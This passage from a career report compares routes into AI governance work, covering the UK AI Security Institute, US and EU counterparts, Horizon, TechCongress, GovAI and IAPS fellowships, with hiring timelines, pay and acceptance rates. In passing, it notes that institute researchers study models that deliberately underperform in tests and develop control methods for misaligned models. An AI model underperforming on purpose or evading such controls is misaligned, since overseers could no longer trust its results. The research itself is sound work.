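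She would also need a vacancy. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had eight listings on its job board, and at least four of them only invited people to express interest. By November its careers page had no open technical jobs. However, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the institute is due to receive an additional £120 million, announced on 24 October, but doesn't say how much will pay for staff.

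It is unclear how long researchers stay, because the institute doesn't appear to publish its staff turnover. Many people hired in 2024 had contracts of up to two years, so they had to renew or leave by 2026. Wallich says rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, so some may leave even when they could stay.

Several of the institute's leaders have left their posts. Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*, described taking his first government job in 2024 after leading alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute now lists him as its former chief scientist, though he was still advising the Model Transparency team in June 2026. It also lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).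 Senior people have unusual options, so their departures are poor evidence about junior researchers' careers.

A recent reorganisation could make more people leave the institute. Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on his first day as prime minister in July 2026, and the institute moved from there to the Cabinet Office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports a warning from Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. It's too early to tell whether the institute's staff have. *Reflections on AISI*, a first-person account of working there, is more optimistic about government in general. It reports that friction fell over time because good results persuaded officials to give the institute more freedom.

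### The American and European counterparts

The closest American equivalent has the same kind of technical work but far less money and stability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small part of the Department of Commerce, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). At $200,000 a year per employee, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing.

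Salaries are also harder to raise. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) argues that federal pay ceilings would probably make it impossible to keep hundreds of AI specialists on competitive salaries, even if the government could afford the salaries. It also describes permanent federal hiring as slow and rigid, and recommends that the government prepare ways to bring in outside experts quickly during a crisis. These points apply to federal agencies in general and don't establish how long the centre itself takes to hire.

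The centre's recent history would put off many applicants whatever the hiring rules. In April 2026 its director was out within days of starting. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has lost other staff and stopped publishing its research, which matters to researchers because publications help them get their next job. In October, the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

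New staff had reason to worry about their jobs even earlier. On the first day of Trump's second term, OPM suggested that agencies consider dismissing people on probation. Probation covers new recruits, people who have changed agency, and sometimes those newly promoted to management, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). The US institute was little more than a year old, so it would have had many such people. By contrast, a British researcher on a 24-month contract knows when it ends.

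The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. In March 2024 the Commission advertised fixed-term jobs for technology specialists, as contract agents, instead of relying on the long competitions that select permanent officials. The office can use temporary contracts, as the British institute does, but it has much less freedom over pay and nationality, because contract agents normally need EU citizenship and EU staff rules set their pay.

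### Alignment research, governance work or both

The AI Security Institute describes its purpose as research "to enable advanced AI governance", and governments are among the main users of its technical work. Its researchers test models for dangerous abilities and develop safeguards, alignment methods and control methods (ways of keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned).

The Model Transparency team does technical alignment research when it reproduces a known form of misalignment in a model or studies whether models can deliberately underperform in tests. The same job can include reviewing an AI company's safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough to release) and explaining findings to officials. *Reflections on AISI* calls this kind of job "technical work on AI governance".

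The institute has no regulatory power, so its staff can advise a company but can't order it to change a model. Its researchers also don't receive information on how companies train and build their top models. An official at the EU AI Office who uses test results to enforce the law is doing governance work in a stricter sense.

Counts of where fellows end up therefore need to separate the job from the employer. Suppose that, of 100 people who finish a research fellowship, 60 become researchers at companies or nonprofits, 20 join the institute's technical teams and 20 take policy jobs elsewhere. Counting by job gives 80 people in research and 20 in governance. Counting everyone in government as governance gives 60 in research and 40 in governance.

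This report counts the institute's technical staff as researchers, its policy analysts as governance workers, and people who split their time between research and policy work as both. A MATS graduate who joins the Model Transparency team has therefore taken a research job, but governments still gain someone who can tell them whether an AI company's safety claims are sound.

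## The Horizon Fellowship: outside money for jobs in Washington

The UK AI Security Institute can hire quickly because a regulator lets it skip open competition. Private funding has a similar effect in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies to work for up to two years in federal agencies, congressional offices and committees, and think tanks. The host organisation directs the fellow's work.

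### What the fellowship lets people skip

Federal agencies can borrow staff from nonprofits, universities and state governments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. An archived federal guide, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, explains that agencies can appoint them for two years without following competitive-service rules. Federal regulations in the eCFR allow up to two more years if both sides agree. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lets agencies certify which outside organisations are eligible and doesn't ask to see the agreements.

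A borrowed specialist skips the vacancy, questionnaire and list of eligible candidates that Joel has to get through, and her manager doesn't have to find money for her salary. The agency sets its own requirements for the post, so a new PhD who couldn't apply for a GS-12 job might do similar work as a fellow. After a year, she may also have the experience that GS-12 requires.

The paperwork is not much faster, however. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, estimates in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* that these assignments take three to six months on average from the first form to the first day of work, and sometimes a year. The average federal hire takes 101 days. Fellows whose work involves classified information still need a clearance.

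According to the Partnership, borrowed staff must also have been in their current role for at least 90 days. Horizon starts paying fellows only when their placement begins, and it doesn't explain in its adverts how fellows meet this condition.

Congressional offices take fellows under House and Senate rules. The Senate allows fellowships that are mainly for the fellow's education, a description that poorly fits a data scientist who has ten years' experience and is advising a committee on AI.

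### From August to the following summer

Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the advert for the 2026 cohort, gives dates for each step. For a fellow who applied on the last possible day, they were:

| Step | Date | Time since the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | 28 August 2025 | – |
| Most offers | by the end of November 2025 | 3 months |
| Part-time training | January to March 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
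| Matching with a host | April and May 2026 | 7 to 9 months |
| First stipend | summer 2026 | 9 to 12 months |
| End of a 12-month term | summer 2027 | 21 to 24 months |

Applicants answered written questions, had interviews and took short paid work tests. Horizon planned to make most offers within three months, longer than MATS's seven weeks but not unusually long. Most of the wait came after the offer. In training, fellows learned how the federal government works, practised writing policy memos and studied debates about AI and biosecurity. They finished with a weekend in Washington, meeting people who worked in technology policy.

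Horizon then introduced the fellows to possible hosts. Most fellows choose between two or more offers. Horizon used to report that every fellow found a placement. However, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reproduces the advert for the 2027 cohort, gives the rate as "nearly 100%", so presumably at least one fellow has not found one.

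Fellows going to federal agencies may have waited longest. If a fellow matched in mid-April and her agency began the paperwork at once, the usual three to six months would put her first day between mid-July and mid-October. A fair estimate for this group is therefore about a year to the first stipend.

The training is remote and designed to fit around a job, so an engineer can keep her salary until the placement starts. Someone who has just finished a degree needs income from elsewhere for the six months or more between the offer and the first stipend. Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people in executive branch offices as soon as possible, but it is for professionals who already have government or policy experience.

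A fellow who serves one 12-month term and is hired straight afterwards starts her first job almost two years after applying, or nearly three years after if she serves a second term. The delay matters less for her than for a trainee on a course, since she spends the fellowship doing full-time policy work in Washington.

### Pay, and who can apply

Horizon offered 2026 fellows $113,000 a year and junior fellows the equivalent of $75,000 a year, or $37,500 for their six-month term. Both groups also got $15,000 towards health care, up to $3,000 for moving to Washington and another $3,000 for professional development. For 2027 Horizon raised pay to $130,000 for fellows and $78,000 for junior fellows, and added a senior level at $190,000 or more.

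Applicants don't need policy experience. Horizon has taken engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors, and values knowledge and ability above formal credentials. Competitive applicants do need to show that they know their technology, through work, research, policy writing, courses or serious independent study.

Despite this openness, an applicant's level limits where Horizon will place them. A fellow typically has at least three years of relevant full-time experience or a PhD, and a senior fellow has at least 12 years of experience. Joel could therefore apply only as a junior fellow, and Horizon places junior fellows only in think tanks, not in agencies or congressional offices. If he applied by the August deadline and got in, he would spend the following summer and autumn at a policy institute and then still have to look for a government job.

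### What "over 90%" covers

Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles after the fellowship. Its advert for 2026 also gives a figure of 100%, which includes people who went on to graduate programs. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment written for donors, reports that 100% stayed in policy and public service roles and doesn't mention graduate school. Founders Pledge may have written this when very few fellows had finished, or may have shortened Horizon's claim.

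Horizon calculated this figure itself. That is less of a problem than it would be with a large survey, because Horizon had only dozens of alumni in 2025 and could plausibly account for each of them. The bigger uncertainties are what it counted and when. The figure doesn't show how long people stayed in their new roles. Horizon was still using it in July 2026, after federal hiring had fallen by more than half, without saying when it last checked.

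The figure also combines government jobs with policy jobs elsewhere, such as at think tanks. Of 100 alumni, 90 or more work in policy and government, but all of them could be in federal jobs, or hardly any. Nearly all the employers Horizon names are public bodies, such as the State Department and the Government Accountability Office, but Horizon chose these examples and they may not be representative.

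Placement counts help only a little. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had more than 85 fellows and alumni in mid-2025, so perhaps one in six had worked for a member of Congress. The Examiner also names the Defense and Commerce departments, the White House, RAND and the Heritage Foundation as hosts but gives no numbers for them.

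Not all of this work is in AI governance either. When Horizon was a year old, most of its fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. An alumna at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology counts towards the 90% but may never work on AI.

In its advert for a *Program Director*, Horizon reports placing more than 100 specialists through the fellowship. It also reports supporting over 1,000 people through events, advising and headhunting, which led to "many dozens" of job moves. This support is much lighter than a fellowship, and someone who had one advice call and then found a job may well have found it without the call. Counting these people with the fellows would give a larger total but little evidence of how the fellowship affects entry time.

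### The Career Accelerator

Since April 2025 Horizon has also run a Career Accelerator, a part-time, remote program that helps people find their own way into AI policy. Horizon provides a mentor, introductions to hiring managers, help with applications and notice of some unadvertised jobs. Applications for the latest cohort, which runs from September to May, closed on 21 June 2026. The optional training takes up to five hours a week for four to six weeks, and the rest of the program usually takes less than two hours a week.

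Horizon sets no minimum education or experience for the Accelerator, so it suits Joel better than the fellowship. Horizon can't sponsor visas for participants, so it expects most of them to have the right to work in the United States already.

*Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (La Follette School of Public Affairs, 2026), a copy of the program's notice, mentions grants of up to $100,000 per person. The grants can pay for an unpaid internship in Congress, a course or a move to Washington. Only a grant for doing policy work would count as a first stipend.

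Few people will get close to the maximum grant. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, a job advert with a February 2026 deadline, reports 45 participants in the second cohort and 15 grants approved since the launch. Horizon hoped to expand to 100 to 150 participants and give out at least $1 million a year. If every participant got a grant, $1 million would come to about $7,000 to $10,000 each.

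One past participant expected the move into policy to take years and credits the Accelerator with getting them into a policy career within months. Horizon chose that testimonial, and it doesn't appear to have published how many participants found jobs or how soon.

### TechCongress

TechCongress, an older nonprofit, places technologists only in Congress. Travis Moore founded it after six years as a congressional aide, because he could rarely find an expert to answer technical questions. He copied the idea from a fellowship that brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) counts 140 fellows so far, including 16 who began in January 2026. Early-career fellows serve ten months at $6,125 a month, according to TechCongress' *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, and mid-career fellows earn $96,720 a year. Both are well below what Horizon pays.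 Applicants need two years of full-time work or a recent graduate degree. They don't need a security clearance, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*.

TechCongress gives a better idea than Horizon of where fellows go afterwards. Of TechCongress's first 123 fellows, 30 became full-time congressional staff, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. Moore says two-thirds moved into public service or nonprofits. So roughly a quarter stayed in Congress, around 40% went to other public bodies or nonprofits, and the remaining third went elsewhere. If Horizon's alumni followed the same pattern, far fewer than 90% would be in government, though Horizon places many fellows outside Congress, and those fellows may behave differently.

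Some of these people already worked in policy. Lars Erik Schonander was briefing congressional staff on technology for a Washington think tank before he joined TechCongress, and took the fellowship because it felt odd to advise on policy without having worked on Capitol Hill. Victoria Houed had hoped to work on consumer protection and was placed in the Speaker's office. She later moved to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy. The fellowship probably changed her career more than his, but both would count equally in a tally of alumni in policy.

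### Who pays, and what the critics object to

Horizon's critics object mainly to its donors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run by the Meta co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. Good Ventures, which the couple also run, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, and many people in that movement believe badly managed AI could be catastrophic. Many also support limits on selling advanced chips to China.

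The Washington Examiner found two Horizon fellows who had worked on such export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill on chip exports after hosting a fellow, and his office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. These cases show that fellows worked on an issue that some of Horizon's donors care about, but not that a donor influenced the work.

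Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, sees a conflict of interest in any case. He objects that the AI industry is inserting its staff into Congress, where they may write the rules for AI. His objection doesn't apply well to Horizon, because export controls reduce the sales of chipmakers such as Nvidia. But Open Philanthropy was also an early backer of OpenAI, so Horizon's money isn't wholly separate from the industry.

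Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and has many donors, and that host organisations decide what fellows work on. Someone close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Placements in both parties' offices support part of Horizon's reply. But a funder can influence policy without instructing anyone, by paying for more people who know and care about one subject.

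Senate rules already cover part of the problem. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow whose pay comes mainly from one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. Horizon could argue that its range of donors keeps its fellows outside this restriction. If one couple supplied most of the money, the restriction would depend on whether wanting safer AI is an "interest" in the same sense as wanting to sell chips.

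Supervisors must disclose who pays a fellow and how much, but POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* argues that enforcement is weak. POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* reviewed hundreds of fellowships and found that most lasted only a year and paid far less than permanent staff jobs. One fellow, however, stayed almost four years on $120,000, close to the Senate's maximum for staff at the time. Horizon's new pay is higher, though Senate salaries have probably risen since.

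Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, raises a different objection in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. He describes privately funded technology fellowships as broadly positive, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government, but asks why Congress doesn't hire these people itself. Congress once employed such specialists in its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised lawmakers on complex technologies from 1972 until Congress abolished it in the 1990s. The office then cost $22 million a year. Zach Graves, who has argued for rebuilding it, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Such an office would give specialists a first job without donor funding.

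## Think tanks and university policy centres as a quicker way into AI governance

People can also work on AI policy outside government. Think tanks and university policy centres study what governments should do about AI, publish the results and advise officials, legislators and AI companies. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of the first to study AI, began at Yale University in 2016 and is now an independent nonprofit with offices in London and Washington. In Christopher Clay's data on fellowships, only MATS has more people than GovAI.

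GovAI runs its fellowships partly because governments lack staff who understand AI. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, writes in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that expertise inside key institutions, especially government bodies, is "normally uncomfortably scarce". If the fellowships work as he hopes, some fellows should end up working in those institutions.

### Twelve weeks at GovAI

GovAI's seasonal fellowship lasts twelve weeks. Fellows on the research track spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a question with their supervisor and write about it, for example in a report, journal article or op-ed. One former Foreign Office employee used his winter fellowship to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, according to *2026 AI Policy Fellows* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He then joined that think tank as a fellow.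 GovAI fellows also attend seminars and meet people who already work in AI policy.

In summer 2026 GovAI added an applied track for people who don't want to be researchers, such as event organisers, fundraisers and policy advocates. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, propose many of the projects. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, past projects include a series of memos on current policy questions and a training programme for policymakers.

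GovAI has no strict degree requirements, but it expects the best research candidates to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience, so beginners can apply but may not often get in. Applicants first send a written application, and GovAI asks some of them to take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes. Those who get through do a paid work test at home, followed by an interview and reference checks. The dates below are for someone who met the deadline in GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*.

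| Step | Date | Time since the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | 12 July 2026 | – |
| Paid work test | August 2026 | 3 to 7 weeks |
| Interview and references | September 2026 | 7 to 11 weeks |
| Decision | October 2026 | about 3 months |
| First stipend | 18 January 2027 | just over 6 months |
| Fellowship ends | 9 April 2027 | almost 9 months |

The wait for the first stipend is 190 days, almost twice the average time to hire for a US federal job. For Joel, the hypothetical policy graduate, a successful application to the Department of Commerce would therefore probably be quicker than one to GovAI, and it would get him a job.

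GovAI can choose fellows in less than six months. It accepted applications for its summer 2026 Washington fellowship until 1 March, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. It planned to run that cohort at the same time as the London one, which began on 8 June, so the wait from deadline to start was probably about 14 weeks. For summer 2027, the deadline for both cities is 22 November 2026 and fellows start on 7 June, so Washington applicants will wait 28 weeks, about twice as long as the year before. The earlier deadline gives fellows more time to leave a job or arrange a visa, but it also adds more than three months to the wait for the first stipend.

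London fellows receive £12,000 (about $16,000), plus help with travel. This report counts the twelve-week training placement as a first stipend rather than a first job, although GovAI calls the payment a salary. The Washington fellowship pays $21,000. MATS will pay $19,200 for twelve weeks this winter and also covers housing, which GovAI doesn't offer in either city.

### About one place for every 220 applications

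GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024, and hosted 81 seasonal fellows. (Garfinkel's introduction to the annual report gives 74, perhaps because the higher figure includes part-time fellows.) Dividing 81 by 18,000 gives an acceptance rate of 0.45%, compared with 5.7% at MATS in summer 2026.

The 0.45% rate is approximate. GovAI reports the 18,000 applications in its account of the fellowship but doesn't say whether they include applications for other posts. In addition, the fellows who started in January 2025 applied in 2024, when there were fewer applicants. But even if only half of the 18,000 applications were for the fellowship, the rate would still be below 1%.

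In 2025 Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships for people entering AI safety, a term he uses for both technical and governance work. As far as he knew, only three were for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. The three exclude many governance fellowships, including GovAI's main track, that train researchers.

Someone who makes six independent applications a year, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 6% chance of an offer within a year. Most people who try to enter AI governance only through fellowships will therefore still be trying after several years, so the dates in the table apply to very few of them.

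*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that at least a few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, and suggests that they may have struggled to find applicants who met the basic requirements. Its best guess is that the number of people finishing governance fellowships each year is in the mid-hundreds, far fewer than finish research programmes. More money would probably pay for more places, but to fill them, organisers would also have to accept people they now turn down or find better applicants.

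### IAPS, Talos and the larger think tanks

IAPS, a nonpartisan American think tank, runs a similar fellowship. The think tank works on subjects such as chip export controls and ways to verify international AI agreements. Fellows start with two weeks in Washington, where they meet policy experts and plan their projects. They then work for ten weeks with a mentor from IAPS or elsewhere.

| | GovAI London | GovAI Washington | IAPS |
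|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2027 | 18 January to 9 April | 18 January to 9 April | 22 February to 14 May |
| Pay | £12,000 | $21,000 | $18,000 (senior fellows $24,000), plus $3,000 in Washington or London |
| Degree required | none | none | none stated |
| Places | around 100 a year with Washington | about 20 per cohort | up to 45 |
| Work visa | GovAI sponsors one | US work rights needed | none, but remote work is possible |

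Applicants for the spring 2027 round were due to get first-stage results by mid-October, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. The next stage was a written task and a short recorded interview, followed by a live interview in November and decisions by early December. Someone who applied in mid-September would wait a little over five months for the first stipend. IAPS doesn't say how many people apply.

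IAPS doesn't expect technical expertise or earlier policy work, but it has attracted very experienced people. Before her fellowship, Yvette Bourcicot was one of the most senior civilian officials responsible for US Army personnel. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists Andrea Fiegl, who had more than 20 years' experience and had run a technology office at USAID, the US foreign aid agency. A 24-year-old like Joel is unlikely to compete with them directly, because IAPS pays senior fellows on a separate scale, but senior fellows take up some of the same 45 places.

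More than half of IAPS's last cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks. A spring 2027 fellow who did the same would finish between mid-June and early August, up to 11 months after applying.

Talos trains people for AI policy work in Europe. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* counts seven people who did both Talos and GovAI. Talos doesn't always lead straight to a policy job. As a Talos fellow, Zoe Tzifa-Kratira worked on proposals for keeping AI systems' reasoning open to inspection. In summer 2026 she was in another fellowship, at ERA, testing how well AI models keep secrets, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*.

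RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are larger and better known in Washington, and both have hired people who trained at GovAI. RAND has also hired former IAPS fellows. CSET's interim executive director, Helen Toner, sits on GovAI's board, and Mauricio Baker of RAND has supervised IAPS fellows. Because of these connections, a fellow who does good work can become known to several possible employers within a few months. But if most of these employers know each other, a candidate who makes a poor impression on one may find it harder to get hired by another.

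### Why a think tank can take people an agency can't

A nonprofit has to follow ordinary employment law, but no statute requires it to advertise every post, rank applicants or give each job a grade. GovAI can hire a new PhD for work that a US agency would advertise at GS-12, a grade for which a new PhD wouldn't qualify. It can also consider people of any nationality for its London fellowship. Some recruits need background checks, but most think-tank work uses public information and so doesn't require a security clearance.

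GovAI can decide quickly when it isn't filling a whole cohort. It now offers a one-year salaried post to people who want to found an organisation in AI governance or safety, and says it aims to make a final decision within six weeks of the first conversation. The scheme is too new to know whether GovAI meets this target, and successful applicants would presumably still need time to leave their previous jobs.

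The selection tests also suit the work. Applicants for policy analysis jobs can show in a short paid task whether they reason well and write clearly. A staff member can read the result in about an hour, and learns more from it than from the self-rating questionnaires that US agencies have often used. A written task is a weaker test of whether a person can persuade a doubtful official or recognise when a bill has a chance of passing.

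Grants let these organisations grow much faster than an agency that needs a budget from a legislature. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and increased its number of seasonal fellows from 36 to 81. It opened its Washington fellowship that October, while federal agencies were cutting back on hiring.

GovAI, however, depends on a small group of donors, including Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which was also Horizon's first funder. If one of them changed its priorities, GovAI might have to cut places as quickly as it added them. People who object to donor-funded staff in Congress could also object to donor-funded advice, although think tank publications name their authors.

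### Living in the capital and learning how government works

Both of GovAI's fellowships are in person. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that people working on American AI policy usually have to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and that those working on EU policy will probably have to live in Brussels. IAPS lets fellows work remotely for the last ten weeks, which makes a first stipend easier to take up but may not help them find a permanent post.

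Visas cause further delay. GovAI sponsors three-month work visas for its London fellows, who have to stay in the country where they applied while officials process the application. It doesn't sponsor visas for its Washington fellows, according to *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, and accepts only people who already have the right to work in the United States. A Kenyan economist without that right could therefore join the London cohort but not the Washington one, and to stay in London longer than three months she would need an employer willing to sponsor a longer visa.

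Learning how politics works takes longer than getting a visa or finding a flat. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists what governance jobs can demand, including knowledge of how agencies and regulations work, good relations across party lines, a sense of political timing and the patience to accept a partial win. It adds that much of this is hard to learn from reading, so employers often expect candidates to have worked with government institutions. A fellow who joins a ministry after three months at GovAI will probably know more about AI than most of her colleagues but much less about how the ministry makes decisions.

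GovAI also teaches people who already have that political knowledge. Its US AI Policy Program, a free course for policy professionals in government and think tanks, ran for 12 weeks from September 2026 and took five hours a week. Staff in government offices can also ask to do the Washington fellowship part-time. A congressional aide can use what she learns from sixty hours of reading and seminars in the job she already has, so she has no entry time, though the course won't make her an expert. A government that needs people who understand AI may get some of them faster this way than by waiting for fellows to get through its hiring process.

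### Where GovAI's fellows go

About 60% of GovAI's alumni had a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship ended. At that rate, about 49 of the 81 fellows in 2025 would have one, and the other 32 would mostly be in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including technical AI safety.

The 60% is more useful than most alumni figures because GovAI counted everyone at the same point in their careers. For a winter 2027 fellow, that point would be April 2028, 21 months after the application deadline. If her cohort does as well as earlier ones, she has a 60% chance of a longer-term role by then, and she may find it much sooner. The 80% or 90% that some research fellowships report isn't directly comparable because it covers more kinds of work.

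It is less clear what GovAI counts as a longer-term role. Some fellows stay on as Research Scholars, a one-year visiting post that GovAI gave to 15 people in 2025. Under the definitions used here, that is a second fellowship. The next step at GovAI is a Research Fellow post, which despite its name is a job with a renewable two-year contract. GovAI doesn't say which of these posts it included in the 60%, or how many alumni it traced.

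It also doesn't give the number of the 60% who work in government. The employers it lists for its 2025 fellows are the UK AI Security Institute, three think tanks or nonprofits, two AI companies and an industry body. Garfinkel adds the US Senate as a destination for alumni of GovAI's programmes. Of the three places the annual report lists Research Scholars going after their year, only the AI Security Institute is part of government. The others are Microsoft and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

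GovAI's adverts list more public bodies, such as the National Security Council and the Department of Commerce. But that list covers staff and affiliates as well as alumni, and some of them may have worked in government before joining GovAI. IAPS says its alumni have gone into government, industry and think tanks, but the seven employers it names are all think tanks, nonprofits or university centres.

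Most of the people the programmes feature as examples also took work outside government. Vinay Hiremath, a software engineer, did a fellowship at IAPS in 2024 and then accepted a post at GovAI. After her ERA fellowship, Claire Dennis pursued openings at the United Nations and in the US government, and later held posts at GovAI and Microsoft. Bourcicot and Fiegl went from senior government posts to a think-tank fellowship. ERA's summer 2026 cohort also includes a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office and a British civil servant who had led forecasting projects.

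Clay similarly found that most fellows still working in AI safety were in the nonprofit sector. This finding is as rough as his 80% estimate, though, and it covers MATS and other technical programmes as well as GovAI, IAPS and Talos.

Some people move from a think tank into government, at least for a time. GovAI arranges part-time and full-time secondments to public bodies, which in 2025 included the British technology department and the OECD. Markus Anderljung, who directs GovAI's policy and research, was seconded to the UK Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist and later returned to GovAI. A secondment gives a researcher some of the practical experience that governance employers ask for, without first having to win a permanent civil service job.

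The evidence is better for fellowships inside government. The People Lab, a research group at the Harvard Kennedy School, studied more than 2,000 applicants to four US public-sector fellowships and compared the fellows with finalists who didn't take part. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than those finalists to have a government job, according to The People Lab's *All Projects*. They were still significantly more likely to work in government up to eight years after starting.

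Finalists are a good comparison group because they wanted the same thing and nearly got it. The programmes may have picked the people who were most committed to public service, though, which would make the effect look larger than it was. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) suggests that such fellowships may help because they simplify applications and introduce people to government early in their careers. A GovAI fellow writes about government from outside, so she gets neither benefit directly. The 30-point effect therefore can't be assumed to apply to think tanks.

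The Scoville Fellowship is a closer match, since it places recent graduates with peace and security organisations in Washington. Its *Post Fellowship Careers* lists former fellows in the White House science office, the Treasury and the Department of Justice. This shows that people can move from an outside organisation into federal work, perhaps many years later, but the list is selective and doesn't include the number of others who tried.

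GovAI has recently built its first full database of what alumni do after its programmes. If it published how many were working in government one year and five years after their fellowships, readers could see how often a think tank fellowship leads to public service. Fellowship finalists would make a good comparison group, as finalists did in the Harvard study.

### What a researcher can influence, and what only an official can do

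A think-tank researcher can choose a neglected question and publish an answer that officials can use. In December 2025 GovAI's Luca Righetti estimated how much AI might add to the risk of bioterrorism. He considered a case in which AI helped many more science graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza and plan attacks with them. He concluded that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, equivalent to about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and reached similar central estimates, with a lot of uncertainty.

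The estimate gives governments a reason to test models for this ability, but Righetti can't order a company to run the test, and he can't decide how large a risk the public should accept. A legislature can require testing by law, and a regulator with the right powers can demand the results and fine a company that refuses.

Outsiders sometimes help write the rules. Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. During her fellowship, Bourcicot worked with the nonprofit The Future Society to help implement American state laws on AI safety. IAPS fellows may also review draft legislation. In each case, someone with public authority has to adopt and enforce the wording.

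GovAI's researchers can also influence AI companies without going through government. They give companies feedback on their safety frameworks, which set out what model abilities would be too dangerous and what the company will do about them. Companies can adopt this advice immediately or ignore it. One GovAI team proposed that outside reviewers check whether companies follow their frameworks, but companies don't have to let reviewers in unless a law or contract requires it.

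Government jobs don't automatically come with these powers either. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, for example, don't have them. An adviser to a senator has no vote, but she can propose a clause to someone who does. As a junior analyst at the Department of Commerce, Joel would have little say over the department's decisions about AI. But he would be working there when it drafted its guidance on testing, while a GovAI researcher with a better idea would have to persuade someone like him to read her paper.

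## How the routes compare, and what explains the difference

People who succeed on their first application usually start earning a little sooner in the US civil service than at MATS. The autumn 2026 MATS fellows waited 113 days from the application deadline to their first day. The average federal hire takes 101 days, about 91 of them after the person applies. The time hiring takes therefore can't explain a gap of years between entering research and entering public service.

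The table measures time from the application deadline and covers only successful applications. Federal agencies and the UK AI Security Institute hire people directly, so people who take those routes are first paid when they start their first job.

| Route | Days to first stipend or salary | Time to first job | Acceptance rate | Formal requirements | Pay | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 113 | 6 months to 2 years | 5.7% (summer 2026) | aged 18 or over | $5,000 a month plus housing | share of alumni with jobs |
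| Anthropic Fellows, July 2026 | 78 | 7 to 12 months for those Anthropic hires | unpublished | Python; right to work in the US, UK or Canada | $3,850 a week | number of applicants |
| Other research fellowships (Pivotal, LASR Labs) | 56 to 113 | 4 months at the earliest | about 3% (Pivotal) | vary | £15,000 for 13 weeks (LASR Labs) | typical time to a job |
| US federal civil service | about 91 | about 91 days | unpublished | citizenship; degree or experience for the grade | set by grade | applicants per AI policy post |
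| UK AI Security Institute, research posts | 70 to over 120 (estimate) | same | unpublished | baseline vetting | £65,000 to £145,000 | actual hiring times |
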